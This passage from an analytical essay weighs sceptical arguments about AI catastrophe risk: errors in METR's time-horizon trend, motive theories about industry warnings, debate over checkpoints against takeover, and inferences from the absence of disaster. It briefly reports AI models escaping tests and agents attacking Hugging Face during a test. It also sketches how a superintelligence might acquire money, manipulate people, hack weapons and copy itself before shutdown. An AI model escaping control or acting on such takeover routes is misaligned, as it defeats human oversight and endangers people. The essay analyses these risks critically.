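Suppose that Witkin is right and all the human times are too long by the same factor f. The true horizons are then shorter by f. With a doubling every seven months, models reach any given true horizon later by

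7 × log₂ f months.

| Human times too long by a factor of | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2.3 (ErnestScribbler's estimate of a possible error) | 8 months |
| 5 | 16 months |
| 10 | 23 months |
| 18 | 29 months |

Even the largest error on Witkin's list would delay a forecast date by less than two and a half years. METR similarly says that even if its measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead to striking results within a decade.

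Witkin replies that the errors probably aren't uniform. Experts might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make the real curve flatter. If the one-minute tasks were timed correctly but the 16-hour tasks really took 1.6 hours, growth that looks like 9.9 doublings would be only 6.6, and the doubling time would be 10.5 months instead of 7. METR's published margins of error don't cover this, because they treat the human times as fixed. ErnestScribbler's reanalyses never changed the doubling time by more than 10 per cent, so an error this large would have to come from something they didn't cover.

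Witkin's objections are about when systems will reach a given level. A longer doubling time gives people more years to prepare, which could improve safeguards, but it doesn't show what the systems would aim at.

Discrediting the chart also discredits evidence that could reassure people. METR used a time-horizon measurement when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of sabotage. If the measurements are worthless, they can't help show that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

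### Who profits from the warning

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $2 trillion. In its prospectus, which has 93 pages of risk factors, the company warns that AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In an essay reposted by nuclear-news as *The Superintelligence Racket* (2026), Alberto Toscano argues that the industry's warnings and its pursuit of profit have become a single enterprise. In his view, the companies want rules that protect the dominant firms and a state that will support their enormous investments. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry.

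The prospectus is weak evidence for this. Companies selling shares have to disclose serious risks, and lawyers tend to include every risk that an investor might later cite in court. Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* reports that investors bought the shares despite the warnings. One financier compared buying them to catching the last plane out of Saigon, a final chance to make money before things get worse. These purchases don't show that the warnings attracted investors.

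Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to the motive theories in October 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argues first that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars.

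He argues next that the leaders of AI companies held these views before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In February 2015, ten months before starting OpenAI, Sam Altman said superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Omohundro's paper on AI drives is even older. This is strong evidence against Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story, because the story predates the companies that now tell it.

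It is weaker evidence that the story is true. People who thought AI would be immensely powerful were more likely than others to found AI companies, so the founders' belief isn't surprising. Some of the outsiders also have connections to the industry. Alexander lists Paul Christiano among the people who left, but Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

Alexander's last argument is that the supposed plots would be incredibly stupid. Big Technology gives a reason to agree when it says that frightening politicians could lead to hearings, pauses and lower revenue. It also said the warnings might hurt the companies' plans to sell shares. Anthropic's valuation suggests the warnings did little damage to those plans, though nobody knows what the valuation would have been without them.

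Alexander goes too far in calling the motive theories "clearly false". A company can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still lobby for rules that hurt its smaller rivals. We have to look at who benefits from the rules to find out whether the company has captured its regulators. An industry can also complain of capture to defeat regulation it dislikes, as the LessWrong post *reverse regulatory capture* describes.

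If a company would issue the same warning whether or not AI was dangerous, as cynics claim, its warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, and we should ignore it rather than treat it as a sign of safety. The same test applies to reassurance. Alexander notes that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. That financial interest doesn't make LeCun wrong about evolution.

Questions about insiders' competence are more useful than questions about their sincerity, because a virologist, for example, can check a claim about viruses without guessing why someone made it. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* repeats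 Marcus's complaint that many worried insiders know very little about the fields where they expect the catastrophe to begin. Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerates how soon AI could do such harm, but finds Coxon's account of thinking inside the companies plausible and disconcerting.

In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that few people consider that the warnings may be sincere but wrong. The sincerity of the people giving the warnings does not make their premises any less doubtful.

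### Distraction, frailty and checkpoints

Swoboda and colleagues thought philosophers had neglected the arguments sceptics make in newspapers and interviews, so they reconstructed three of them as premises and conclusions. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. That affiliation is a reason to check their reasoning, which is easy because they set it out plainly.

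The first argument, stated in Ball's title, is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence of this. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Companies' interest in AI may have grown because of ChatGPT rather than stories about extinction. This evidence predates the alarm of 2026 and needs updating. But even if the distraction were real, it would only justify talking less about extinction and wouldn't show that extinction is unlikely.

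Critics also argue that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as greed or carelessness, so we should work on those and needn't study AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study takeover to know which failings matter. And if every mistake by a developer counts as a human failing, the claim is true of all technology and therefore uninformative.

Richards and colleagues make the most interesting of the three arguments. They argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and that a superintelligence would see this and want to preserve us. In their view, it could do without us only in a fully automated economy, and people would have many chances to intervene before they finished building one.

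Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could acquire money, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and copy itself before anyone switched it off. This reply makes the later checkpoints look useless, but relies heavily on how superintelligence is defined. Being better than people at nearly every intellectual task doesn't automatically give a system control of a power station. Richards and colleagues have shown that an early takeover would be difficult, while their critics have asserted that a clever enough system would find a way.

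The earlier checkpoints are more promising, but only if people recognise them and stop. Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading company joined the proposed pause in 2023. The record in 2026 is mixed. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, while Anthropic said it had passed its own threshold for automated research and was evaluating the implications.

Richards and colleagues also infer from researchers' behaviour that the researchers don't really expect a catastrophe, because if they did, they would want to stop. But people can work on something they fear because they think others would do it worse. Hinton described this reasoning when he discussed Anthropic with Channel 4 News, though he would rather slow everyone down. The survey Alexander cites also suggests that many researchers take the risk seriously and carry on.

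### No disaster yet

Critics who only ask for a missing premise don't have to prove anything about the future. Those who conclude that we are safe do, and they often rely on the fact that nothing terrible has happened or that AI is spreading slowly.

A *Foreign Affairs* analysis, reported in Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, notes that recent incidents in which AI models escaped from tests have not caused large-scale damage, but warns that luck can run out. Arithmetic supports the warning. If the risk of catastrophe had been 50 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one in the four years since ChatGPT appeared would have been 1 in 16. At 5 per cent a year, it would have been 0.95^4, or 81 per cent. Four years without a catastrophe are therefore good evidence against a 50 per cent annual risk but hardly any evidence against a 5 per cent risk, which would still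 be alarming. They are weaker still as evidence about future systems, because the early chatbots couldn't have caused a catastrophe whatever their aims.

Pandemics, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as an example of neglected risk, show why a quiet period is weak grounds for comfort. The years before COVID-19 were quiet too, even though governments never carried out most of the preparations that at least 11 high-level panels have recommended since the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

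Slow adoption is better evidence, and Narayanan offers an explanation for it. He divides most intellectual work into deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result, each taking about a third of the effort. In software, AI now does most of the middle part. If that part took no time and the others stayed the same, the job would take two thirds as long, so people would work only 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan says the first and last parts have grown, because someone still has to choose the problem and take responsibility for the result.

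Mounk asked whether this was just a stage, since new companies might organise themselves around AI and need far less human judgement. Narayanan regards that as a central disagreement with his critics. It matters for safety as well as for jobs, because the people who decide and deliver are also a safeguard, and companies that removed them to save money would lose that safeguard.

AI systems can be dangerous before they are widely adopted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test at OpenAI. A critic who infers safety from slow diffusion would therefore have to show that serious harm must pass through the same bottlenecks as useful work.

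Narayanan's more modest claim is that slow change will let governments use ordinary policy tools. But he also says that they took well over a decade to take social media seriously, and that they will have to respond faster to AI. Decades of warning would be enough if governments acted on them, but an adoption curve can't show whether they will.
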